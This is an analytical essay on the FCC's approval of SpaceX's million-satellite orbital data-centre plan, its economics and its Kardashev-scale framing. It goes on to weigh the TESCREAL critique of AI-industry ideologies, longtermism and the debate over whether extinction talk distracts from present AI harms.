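FCC rules normally give an operator six years to deploy half its satellites and nine years to deploy all of them, and most operators have to post a bond of up to $5 million. In its *Waiver Requests*, SpaceX asked the FCC to excuse it from both requirements. It argued that they exist to stop companies hoarding radio spectrum, and that it could not hoard spectrum with occasional backup links that claim no protection from interference. The FCC still set deadlines, but they were more generous than usual. The dates below come from IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite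 Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026), and the power and pace are calculated from the satellite numbers.

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Peak power at 250 kW each | Average pace since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 | 250 kilowatts | |
| 25 November 2035 | 100,000 | 25 gigawatts | 50,000 a year |
| 25 November 2038 | 500,000 | 125 gigawatts | 133,000 a year |
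| 25 November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250 gigawatts | 250,000 a year |

SpaceX can lose the authorisation if it misses a deadline. The licence runs for 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite is working properly.

Another condition, on altitude, may matter sooner. The FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 kilometres. To go higher, SpaceX must submit a final plan and get the licence modified. Every satellite in the March layout would fly above 680 kilometres, so SpaceX could not yet deploy any of them. RBC-Ukraine's later *SpaceX хоче вивести на орбіту мільйон супутників Starmind* puts the lowest orbits at 550 kilometres, which would let SpaceX begin with those.

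SpaceX had also asked to leave dead satellites from the higher orbits in "graveyard" orbits around the Earth, or send them into orbit around the Sun, instead of burning them up in the atmosphere. The FCC did not agree because SpaceX had given it too little information. Any dead satellites sent around the Sun would have been the only part of Starmind to orbit it, as the collectors in a Dyson swarm would.

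### Amazon, Viasat and the astronomers

Amazon, which is building its own satellite internet network, asked the FCC to reject the application. Crisolago, in *Amazon tried to kill Musk’s plan for 1 million AI satellites*, quotes Amazon's claim that "deploying one million satellites would take more than 220 years". That is about 4,500 satellites a year, and meeting the last deadline would take about 55 times that pace. Amazon's figure is a poor forecast if SpaceX's much larger rocket, Starship, flies often. Amazon also complained that every other operator would have to plan around a constellation that might never exist.

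SpaceX replied in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that Amazon was contradicting itself by calling the plan both speculative and anticompetitive. The two complaints are compatible, because rivals may have to allow for satellites that SpaceX never launches. SpaceX's better answer was that it had not asked for exclusive use of any orbit or frequency.

Five days after the petitions arrived, and before SpaceX had replied to them, Carr wrote on X that Amazon should worry about falling roughly 1,000 satellites short of its own next deadline. Amazon's lateness has no bearing on whether SpaceX can launch a million satellites. In March Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, applied to launch up to 51,600 satellites for computing in orbit, according to StartupCafe's *SpaceX primește aprobarea autorităților din SUA*, so Bezos's companies do not object to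 the idea itself.

The satellite operator Viasat objected on grounds of radio interference and collisions. On interference SpaceX had a good reply: Viasat had assumed that all the satellites would use their radios all the time, whereas SpaceX wanted them only for fixing faulty laser links. (It also urged the FCC to cancel Viasat's own licences over a separate dispute.)

SpaceX was less convincing about crowding. It calculated that its satellites would occupy only 0.005 per cent of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up. It got this figure by adding the volumes of imaginary tubes, one kilometre wide, around each orbit. The arithmetic is right, but the share of space filled doesn't show how often satellites cross paths or how accurately they must steer.

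SpaceX also told the FCC that it had only one inactive satellite in orbit, out of more than 10,000. That is a very good record, but most Starlink satellites fly at around 550 kilometres, where the thin upper atmosphere drags a dead one down within a few years. At 950 kilometres it could stay up for centuries. If one in a thousand of the million Starmind satellites failed beyond control, there would be a thousand dead ones. The astrophysicist Adam Becker and others worry about a chain reaction, in which each collision produces fragments that cause more collisions. The FCC's separate review of the higher orbits is a reasonable response if it happens before the satellites go up.

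The American Astronomical Society objected to the light the satellites would reflect, their radio noise and their heat. Infrared telescopes have to pick out faint objects against the background glow of the sky, and a million warm radiators would brighten that glow. In 1960, Dyson told astronomers to look for the same kind of waste heat as a sign of alien industry.

SpaceX says it aims to make the satellites too faint to see except under the darkest skies, and that it will work with the National Science Foundation (NSF) on the infrared problem, for which no accepted standard exists. The FCC considered the promise to work with the NSF enough to address concerns about optical astronomy, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026). The AAS replied that the licence does not formally require coordination. It credits SpaceX with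 making Starlink less disruptive, which gives some reason to trust the promise, but astronomers could do little if SpaceX broke it.

Other objections were that the launches would pollute the atmosphere and that satellites would burn up in it. The FCC received about 1,500 comments. It said that rocket emissions were outside its authority and declined to carry out an environmental review, relying partly on a policy it had adopted in October, under which American environmental law doesn't cover activities in space. SpaceX had argued for the same reading of the law and said that other agencies already review launches.

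In *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX's 1 Million Data Center*, Conley quotes Tim Whitehouse of Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, who called the approval "reckless". Earthjustice, a group of environmental lawyers, says the FCC ignored the law. The exemption applies to activities whose effects fall entirely outside the United States, so it is hard to apply to satellites that burn up over the whole planet. Even if the FCC is right about the law, reviewing launches one site at a time is a poor way to find out what a million satellites would do to the atmosphere.

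### Whether computing in orbit pays

SpaceX promises "transformative cost and energy efficiency" from near-constant sunlight. Satellites in the sun-synchronous half of the March layout would have that sunlight, but a satellite in one of the 30-degree orbits would spend between about a fifth and a little over a third of each circuit in the Earth's shadow. It would enter the shadow more than 5,000 times a year, for up to about 35 minutes at a time. Keeping 120 kilowatts of chips running through the longest of these periods would take 70 kilowatt-hours from its batteries, roughly what an electric car holds. Without that power, the chips, which are the most expensive part of a data centre, would sit idle.

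Space is cold, but a satellite, like Mercury, can lose heat only by radiating it. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a perfect radiator of 110 square metres would have to run at about 99 °C to shed 120 kilowatts from one face, or about 40 °C if it radiated from both. Electronics can tolerate the lower temperature. A real radiator also absorbs some heat from the Sun and the Earth, so it would have to run hotter or be larger. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, named heat and collisions among the main challenges for orbital data centres. On these numbers, cooling looks like a matter of weight and cost, and physics does not rule the design out.

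Weight matters because SpaceX has to launch it. The launch cost for each watt of computing is

launch price per kilogram / watts of computing per kilogram

Introl, a company that installs data-centre equipment, reports SpaceX's projection that a million tonnes of satellites would provide 100 gigawatts, or 100 watts per kilogram. Launching each watt of capacity costs $30 at $3,000 a kilogram, roughly what a customer pays today, and would cost $2 at $200 a kilogram. Once in orbit, the satellite pays nothing for electricity, while a data centre on the ground paying 6 cents per kilowatt-hour spends about $2.60 per watt over five years.

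This comparison helps to explain a figure in Head Topics' *FCC Approves SpaceX OneWeb 1M Satellite Constellation With Waiver Delay*. The news aggregator's article says orbital data centres become viable at a launch price of $200 a kilogram, but it doesn't show the calculation behind that number. SpaceX would have to cut launch prices to about a fifteenth of today's and build light enough satellites just to reach rough equality. At 100 watts per kilogram, a satellite with 120 kilowatts of computing could weigh only 1.2 tonnes, including several hundred square metres of solar panels. If it weighed four times as much, launching each watt would cost $8 even at $200 a kilogram.

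Cheap launches would still not make AI much cheaper. Filling a data centre with AI chips costs tens of dollars per watt wherever it is, so electricity is a small part of the bill. Chips in orbit also have to survive radiation, and no technician can replace them when they fail. The better commercial argument for orbit is that companies could avoid waiting for grid connections and facing opposition from people who live near data centres, including SpaceX's own near the border of Mississippi and Tennessee. A company might pay more for power if it could get its chips running a year earlier.

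The launches would be on a new scale. If Starship carries 100 tonnes, a million satellites of 1.2 tonnes each would need 12,000 flights. If half of the satellites went up in the last two years before the 2040 deadline, SpaceX would have to make about eight flights a day. If each satellite lasted five years, it would also have to launch 200,000 replacements a year. According to *Astronomers push back as SpaceX wins licence for up to 1mn Starmind* (2026), a Columbia University paper on energy policy has also cautioned about the scale of launching that such plans require.

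Others are testing the idea. In October 2026 Google launched a test satellite with four of its AI chips and 1,000 watts of solar power, and China had put a computing satellite into orbit the month before. Google's satellite may show whether AI chips keep working in orbit, but its power supply is 1/250 of a Starmind satellite's. No one has yet run a system large enough to show what a watt of computing in orbit costs.

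### How far a million satellites go towards the Sun's power

A million satellites at 250 kilowatts each would total 250 gigawatts, about half of America's average electricity consumption. Building them would be an enormous industrial achievement, but their combined power would be only about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the Sun's output, or less than one part in a thousand trillion. It would barely raise humanity's position on Sagan's scale from about 0.73.

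| Power added in space | Number of Starminds | Humanity's Kardashev rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7301 |
| Starmind, 2.5 × 10¹¹ watts | 1 | 0.7306 |
| A millionth of the Sun's output, 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts | 1.5 billion | 1.46 |
| The Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.06 |

The third row is there because Musk posted in June 2026 about using a millionth of the Sun's power, which is about 2,200 times all the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Satellites in Starmind's orbits could never collect that much. Even if they formed a solid shell 1,002 kilometres up, they would catch only about a third more sunlight than the Earth does now.

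The collectors would therefore have to orbit the Sun, and SpaceX could not launch them all from Earth. If they produced 100 watts per kilogram, they would weigh nearly four thousand times as much as everything people have built. Launching them at a million tonnes a year, the rate in SpaceX's projection, would take 3.8 billion years. Even if the collectors were five hundred times lighter, it would take more than seven million years.

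Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a vaguer suggestion on the comedian Theo Von's podcast in July 2025. He wondered aloud whether people might build a big Dyson sphere around the solar system instead of covering the Earth in data centres, but gave no plan. Taken literally, a sphere that enclosed the planets out to Neptune would need 900 times the area of one at the Earth's distance from the Sun and would catch no more sunlight.

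SpaceX could defend the phrase "first step" by counting doublings. It takes 20 doublings to get from one satellite to a million, and about 50 more to reach the whole of the Sun's output, so Starmind would complete more than a quarter of the doublings. The deadlines from 2035 to 2040 require the constellation to double every year and a half, a pace that people who expect an industrial explosion would find quite ordinary.

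However, the later doublings would require factories that copy themselves. Workers and machines on Earth would make every Starmind satellite from materials mined on Earth, without the self-feeding loop in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. Starmind would help indirectly. Cheap launches would make it easier to send the first machines to an asteroid or a planet, engineers would learn to run computers on sunlight in a vacuum, and profits could pay for both. If orbital computing lost money, it would help much less. Even if it were very profitable, somebody would still have to invent the self-copying factory, and a company earning good money from satellites around the Earth might see no reason to try.

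### What the Kardashev scale does for SpaceX

The numbers make the phrase in the application look absurdly grand, but SpaceX didn't rely on it when answering objections. The summary of its March reply doesn't mention Kardashev. SpaceX argues there that demand for AI is surging, that orbital data centres are the most environmentally responsible way to meet it, and that the satellites won't interfere with anyone else. The reported terms of the licence concern deadlines, radio frequencies and debris, and there is no sign that the FCC approved Starmind because it might move civilisation up the Kardashev scale.

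The phrase did give Carr a grander subject than backup radio links. In February he credited it to the applicant, but by November he was making large claims of his own, saying that America was "leading the world into the era of super intelligence". President Trump's administration wants the country to lead in AI, and a project is easier to present as part of that effort if the applicant has already described it as a turning point for civilisation. Critics who regard founders' cosmic visions as an ideology would go further, but a company doesn't need an ideology to flatter a regulator's ambitions.

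Amazon called the application "an exercise in publicity and messaging", and some evidence supports this. SpaceX once sought approval for 42,000 Starlink satellites and has just over 11,000 in orbit. When it applied for a million computing satellites, it also asked the FCC to drop the deadlines and the bond, which would have left it with very little to lose if it never built them. But a plan for 11,000 satellites would also have sounded like publicity not long ago, and SpaceX has put more satellites in orbit than anybody else.

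SpaceX was more cautious with investors. It sold shares to the public for the first time in June 2026 and raised about $85.7 billion, according to its *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). In its filing the month before, it said it expected to begin deploying orbital data centres as early as 2028. It also warned that they relied on "unproven" technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability", according to KSL's *US authorizes SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centers*. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they don't prove that SpaceX privately expects to fail. But the warnings contrast with its assurance to the FCC, two months earlier, that orbital data centres were the most cost-effective way to build computing infrastructure.

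Nobody can say how much of the $85.7 billion was invested with the Sun's power in mind, since the same shares included a part of Starlink and the world's busiest launch business. Musk posted about using a millionth of the Sun's power in the same month as the share sale, but that doesn't show that the post sold any shares. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* reported that the price rose 1.3 per cent to $127.44 on the day of the FCC's decision. That was still below the sale's average of about $134 a share. Investors had known about the application for ten months and may have expected the approval, so the small rise is weak evidence of what they think Starmind is worth.

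## The charge that the scenario serves an ideology

SpaceX's talk of a Kardashev II civilisation probably had little effect on the terms of its licence. Some critics think such visions matter far more inside the AI industry, because they let people building a profitable technology believe they are saving the world.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made the best-known case for this in *The TESCREAL bundle*, which the journal *First Monday* published in April 2024. They asked why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence, and answered that seven overlapping ideologies drive them:

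- **T**ranshumanism: people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman".
- **E**xtropianism: intelligence and order should expand without limit, helped by free markets. This was the first organised form of transhumanism.
- **S**ingularitarianism: self-improving AI will soon bring a rupture in history.
- **C**osmism: our descendants should spread through space and re-engineer the universe. The modern form comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel.
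- **R**ationalism: people can train themselves to reason better. The community grew up around the forum LessWrong.
- **E**ffective **A**ltruism
- **L**ongtermism

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, a transcript of a public conversation between the two, Torres says they coined the acronym TESCREAL to save space, because they kept having to explain in their draft that someone like Bostrom was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the singularity and had helped to found longtermism. The word caught on, and Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, reports that Marc Andreessen for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

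Gebru and Torres claim that these ideologies have a common history, share people and money, descend from eugenics, and drive the race to build AGI. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### People, money and a label

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) draws on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. The evidence about the people involved is good. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and his institute at Oxford later shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yudkowsky founded MIRI, under an earlier name, in 2000 and LessWrong in 2009.

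Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online digest of the paper, lists funding for AI organizations. The investor Peter Thiel gave MIRI more than $1.6 million. The founders of the AI company DeepMind approached him after the 2010 Singularity Summit, and he backed the company. Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist foundation now called Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from companies run by Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud.

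Some of the links are weaker. The digest lists a $5.16 million grant under Musk's company xAI, although its note says the recipient was the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI. Cosmism is also out of place on a list of influential ideologies. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she hadn't known what it was until she read a 2007 book on AGI, and by then she had worked in AI for years.

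A bigger difficulty is that people in the bundle want very different things done about AI.

| Person | Place in the bundle | What they want or have done |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Extropian, singularitarian, rationalist | A worldwide halt to superintelligence |
| Andreessen | Called himself a "TESCREAList" | Development without delay |
| Buterin | Donor to MIRI | Faster progress on defensive technology |
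| Goertzel | Cosmist | To build "transhuman AGI" |
| Musk | Called longtermism close to his philosophy | Signed a letter for a pause, then founded xAI three months later |

Torres answers that "doomers" and accelerationists share a techno-utopian vision and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, quotes Torres as calling the futures imagined by effective altruists and accelerationists "more or less identical". But people's views on the risk that AGI will kill everyone determine whether they want to ban the technology or subsidise it. Longtermists also don't all need the cosmic vision, since Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate supports their case even if people never leave the Earth.

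Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. Someone given the label probably believes that machines could think as well as people do and that how we handle AI will matter enormously, but the label doesn't show which government policies they support.

James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, object to this charge from the left. In their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, which they discussed on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), they accuse the critics of reducing a complicated set of philosophies to a single toxic object and blaming a cabal of Silicon Valley elites for promoting it. They think the left needs its own futurism, which would correct the faults in these philosophies and use technology for human liberation.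 A socialist can want longer lives and better bodies for everyone without wanting Thiel to own the technology that provides them.

Calling the thesis a conspiracy theory goes too far, because Gebru and Torres don't describe a secret plan and they accept that many people working on AI know nothing of these ideologies. But Hughes and Sennesh have a point about the label. It covers both an Extropian who sent a racist e-mail in 1996 and somebody who joined effective altruism in 2015 to buy malaria nets, which makes it easy to forget that the e-mail is poor evidence about the second person.

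### Descent from eugenics

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by encouraging the "fit" to have children and preventing the "unfit" from doing so. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used California's programme as a template. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. They date the second wave to the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within one generation, and they count transhumanism as part of it. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

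An idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. Galton also developed the statistics of correlation, which researchers use every day, including those who study racism. These ideas also have more origins than the single one Globaia identifies. Torres's later reference article *TESCREAL* adds a second, nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. Dyson swarms and the Kardashev scale came from scientists looking for aliens.

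But the assumptions behind an old idea can survive in a new one, so what people in these movements have said since matters more. Globaia collects the paper's evidence, which includes messages from 1996 in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people are having more children, though he also noted there that measured intelligence had been rising and that genetic engineering would probably overtake the problem. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for an anti-Black e-mail he had written in the mid-1990s, but many people found the apology inadequate.

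One of the most telling examples is more recent and concerns IQ rather than ancestry. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a scoring system called PELTIV, short for "potential expected long-term instrumental value". According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, a person with an IQ of 100 would have lost points, and only an IQ above 120 could earn them. People working on poverty or climate change scored low, and people working on AI scored highest. The system was a trial rather than a policy, and it ranked people's usefulness to a movement, not their right to have children. Still, somebody at the movement's main organisation thought it reasonable to rate people partly by IQ.

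Torres goes much further in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, writing that if powerful people in rich countries put longtermism into practice, the result would be "more or less indistinguishable" from what the old eugenicists wanted. The policies longtermists mostly promote, such as research on AI safety and defences against engineered pandemics, give little support to this forecast.

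Gebru and Torres's comparison with eugenics best fits some of the people who welcome machine successors, a group that Gebru and Torres's critics seldom discuss. These people think that a more intelligent kind of being ought to replace a less intelligent one, which resembles Galton's reasoning. Neither Yudkowsky's argument that machines would kill us nor Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury contains such reasoning. The eugenics charge therefore counts against some reasons for wanting the scenario, but it does not affect whether the scenario is possible.

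### Whether the ideology drives the race

The ideologies clearly helped to start the race. Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007, and Shane Legg, who had suggested the term to him, co-founded DeepMind three years later. Gebru first heard effective altruists argue for working on AI more than a decade before she and Torres wrote their paper. She recalls that they were on the fringe then and that many researchers laughed at them. Money from believers mattered a great deal when hardly anyone else would pay for such work.

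It is harder to show that belief drives the race today. Globaia puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at a reported $10 billion, more than 300 times Open Philanthropy's grant, and Microsoft has an obvious commercial reason to invest. The companies probably wouldn't slow down if their founders lost interest in the singularity while their customers kept paying. Gebru and Torres have explained how these companies came to exist and why their leaders talk as they do, but profit and rivalry now explain much of the spending.

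They also make an independent engineering argument, that nobody can properly test a system meant to do any task because there is no defined job to test it against. Meta advertised its model Galactica for summarising papers and solving maths problems, but withdrew the public demonstration in 2022 after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Developers can reply that they test general systems for particular uses, as people do with ordinary computers. This helps when they know the uses in advance, but a system that anybody can put to any purpose will always have some uses that nobody tested.

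### A secular religion

Torres had already argued much of the moral case in a 2021 essay for Current Affairs, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*. Torres had been a longtermist for years and had spent several months as a visitor at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The essay calls longtermism a secular religion that worships "future value". It notes that people have long called the singularity "the rapture of the nerds", and that Thomas Moynihan, a historian at Bostrom's institute, wrote approvingly of a "secularised doctrine of salvation". Gebru and Torres later argued that members of the bundle share the belief that either paradise or the end of the world is coming, and that everything depends on what people do now.

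The scenario does resemble religious belief, and its believers sometimes use religious language themselves, as when accelerationists write of a thermodynamic god. But a prediction can resemble a religious one and still be right. Nuclear war could end civilisation, for example, and Torres's own essay warns of "untold suffering" from climate change. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics. It traces what Gebru and Torres say about the bundle to early and mid-twentieth-century arguments about determinism and Christian millenarianism. This reply has the same weakness as the original charge, because the critics could have borrowed their language from theologians and still be right about longtermism.

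The comparison would be more damaging if the promised future were impossible, since people would then be believing in it on faith. Adam Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, argues along these lines in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). He presents the plans of technology billionaires as a creed that offers salvation, including an escape from death, and he attacks the science behind it. Mars has toxic soil and too little air to shield settlers from radiation. Growth can't go on for ever. At 3 per cent a year, humanity's energy use would match the output of every star in the observable universe in fewer than three thousand years, but most of those stars would be out of reach because light takes billions of years to cross that distance.

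Both objections are sound and defeat some popular visions, but they are much weaker against the machine version of the scenario. Solar collectors don't need air or safe soil, and a Dyson swarm needs only a few dozen doublings, after which growth can stop. Becker also doubts that AI will set off an intelligence explosion. This objection matters more here, but it concerns research and factories, and physics alone can't settle it.

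The charge of ideology also rests on accounts of longtermists suppressing criticism. Torres describes three colleagues who withdrew from joint projects under pressure from longtermists. In another case, Simon Jenkins, an early effective altruist, criticised an idea in the movement's Facebook group. Within an hour somebody had deleted the post, and an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism had telephoned him to object. These accounts come from one side, but they are specific, and Torres claims to have heard several dozen more.

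However, some of the most searching objections to longtermism came from Thorstad and Tarsney, who both worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Greaves was its director, and the institute circulated their papers. Few churches pay people to look for flaws in their central doctrine. "Religion" is therefore mostly wrong as a description of longtermist philosophy, though it better describes people whose confidence rests on an astronomically large number that no observation could change.

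### What the sums say about living people

Torres's most quoted passages are about people alive today. Bostrom had called the worst disasters in history, the world wars among them, "mere ripples" in the big picture, and a collapse of civilisation from which people recover "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres asks readers to imagine Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. One saves a million living people. The other lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, in a world where 10¹⁴ people are still to come. In expected lives the buttons are equal:

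10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶

Torres concludes that the two philosophers would have to toss a coin. The example leaves out that extinction would also kill everyone now alive, so the second button saves, on average, about 80 of today's eight billion people, but this barely affects the comparison. Most people would press the first button without hesitating, and anyone who thinks we owe more to existing people than to possible ones has a reason to.

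Torres then goes further, saying that in Bostrom's example the right thing is obviously to sacrifice billions of people. Bostrom's calculation compares the value of outcomes, so it supports this conclusion only if people may do anything that maximises value, which many longtermists deny. Greaves and MacAskill apply their argument to choices that violate nobody's rights, and MacAskill and Ord both reject doing serious wrong for the sake of the far future.

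Relying entirely on such promises would be naive. Olle Häggström, who himself worries about existential risk, has warned of what political leaders might excuse if they took the arithmetic literally. Bostrom has argued that global surveillance and preventive force should remain options against technologies that could destroy civilisation. The philosopher Alice Crary also complains in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) that longtermists who oppose extreme measures still offer few safeguards against them.

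Longtermists' spending also counts against the charge. Ord founded Giving What We Can to persuade people to donate to the world's poorest. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of work on existential risk, has given hundreds of millions of dollars to global health. People who thought present lives negligible wouldn't do this. But, as Torres might point out, strong longtermism gives them little reason to do it, and their charity may show only that they don't fully act on the theory. Crary notes that MacAskill defends the strong version in academic papers and a weaker one, in which the future is one priority among several, in his popular book. She thinks her criticism applies to both. Torres's buttons, though, are a problem only for people who let expected value decide everything.

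The critics also object to a passage from the 2013 doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, who later worked in longtermist grant-making. He argued that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries innovate more and have larger effects on the future. He has since added a note saying he doesn't think lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and that public health should generally put worse-off countries first. Other things are also far from equal. American regulators commonly value preventing a death at around $10 million, while malaria nets can prevent one for about $5,000, so saving a life in a rich country would need to have some 2,000 times the effect on the future to reverse the usual advice to help poor countries first.

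That is a better defence of the advice than of the reasoning. In Beckstead's argument, the importance of saving people depends on how productive their country is. Torres replies that many countries are poor partly because richer ones colonised and exploited them. A calculation that starts from today's productivity treats the result of that history as a neutral fact.

Longtermists assess wellbeing from what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe, as though they stood nowhere in particular. Crary argues that nobody can recognise structural injustice from that viewpoint, because doing so requires knowing its history and seeing how institutions keep it going. Effective altruists answer that they can evaluate social movements just as they evaluate malaria nets. Crary replies that their method keeps them from seeing what those movements are fighting.

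Her criticism fits a charity that compares only interventions it can easily measure. It is less convincing as a claim about counting in general, since statistics on deaths and incomes have been some of the main evidence of racial injustice. She also says that questions about whether it is good to create more happy people are empty and should be dissolved. But governments affect how many people will exist whenever they set policy on families or emissions, even if they refuse to consider whether creating more people is good.

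Crary and Torres have a stronger case on climate change. Ord puts the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe at one in 1,000 and the chance for AI at one in ten. Because he is ranking threats to humanity's whole future, a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people and left the rest to recover would barely affect the ranking. Crary adds that the ranking could mislead even on Ord's own terms, because Ord accepts that environmental damage might cause political instability and so make other catastrophes more likely. If climate change raised the risk from AI from 10 per cent to 10.5 per cent, that increase would be five times as large as the direct risk from climate change.

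### Authority for the companies

Gebru and Torres argue that by framing AGI as a safety issue, companies can call themselves guardians of humanity while selling unsafe products. Describing machines as minds also helps these companies, because saying that a system "decides" something draws attention away from the company that built it. One of their examples is Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages. Its technology chief said investors walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, although the big models did badly in those languages. One company's experience can't establish how common this is, but it illustrates how claiming to build a system that can do everything might hurt a specialized rival.

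Crary examines the money that donors give to longtermist philosophers and their organisations. Before it collapsed, Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, which MacAskill advised, had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million to another organisation he advised and about $7 million to related projects. She argues that longtermism appeals to rich donors because it leaves the source of their wealth unquestioned and casts them as saviours. Her argument gives us a reason to check longtermist conclusions that suit billionaires, but it can't show that those conclusions are false. Crary also believes that many longtermists are sincere.

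The obvious reply is that the most vocal people warning of AI catastrophe want to put the AI companies out of business. The worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would not win any company customers. The complaint about authority doesn't apply to them, or to the philosophers who have never worked for an AI laboratory.

The charge does fit a company that warns of extinction and builds the technology anyway. Jaiswal reports Gebru and Torres's observation that prominent people who warn of existential risk also say the potential benefits justify it. Such a company can argue that somebody will build superintelligence, so it should be somebody careful. The argument may be sincere, and even correct, but every company that makes it concludes that it should be the one to build superintelligence. Officials can use the same language, as Brendan Carr did when the FCC licensed Starmind.

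### A choice presented as fate

In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine *Noema*, James O'Sullivan challenges that argument's premise that somebody will build superintelligence. He objects that describing superintelligence as on its way treats decisions by particular companies and governments as a force of nature. As a result, he argues, people discuss how to prepare for it and who should manage it, but seldom whether to build it at all or how else to spend the money. He adds that the companies that claim to understand the danger gain influence over the response.

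Sutton speaks of an inevitable succession to AI, Kurzweil gives a date for the singularity, and the *Notes* on effective accelerationism appeal to the will of the universe. Sam Altman has promised "unlimited intelligence and energy" by the end of the decade. They usually don't mention that these outcomes depend on thousands of people continuing to do expensive work that others could forbid.

Some of this is ordinary forecasting. Verdon's claim that America and China would both cheat on a pause is a prediction about two governments, not a claim that physics compels them. But such a prediction can help make itself true. If each side believes the other will never stop, neither has a reason to negotiate, and the race goes on even if they were wrong at the start. A forecaster who leaves out the possibility of an agreement therefore influences the outcome as well as describing it.

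O'Sullivan's complaint is sound against accelerationists and against company leaders who say they have no choice. It is weaker against the people who talk most about extinction. The 2023 letter calling for a pause and Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch a superintelligence make sense only if people can decide whether or when to proceed. Yudkowsky and Soares also treat building superintelligence as conditional in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

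## Does talk of superintelligence distract from present harms?

Many critics who call superintelligence an ideology also claim that talking about it takes attention, money and regulation away from present harms. This could be true even if everyone who warns of extinction is sincere.

The worry that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms is older than ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace it to a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo in *Nature*. The issue became a public dispute in 2023, after two open letters.

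### Two letters and their critics

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published the first letter in March 2023. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories would not (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk were among the first 2,000 signatories. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading scientists and the heads of AI companies, calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

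Three days after the first letter, Gebru replied through her institute, DAIR (2023), together with the colleagues with whom she wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They called it dangerous "to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" and listed three present harms: companies exploit workers and take data without permission, synthetic media spread, and a few people gain ever more power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce. They also wanted gig workers, artists and the people who filter disturbing chatbot output to have a say.

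The reply says the letter addresses none of these harms. This is slightly overstated, because the reply also welcomes the letter's proposal for watermarks, which help people tell synthetic media from real.

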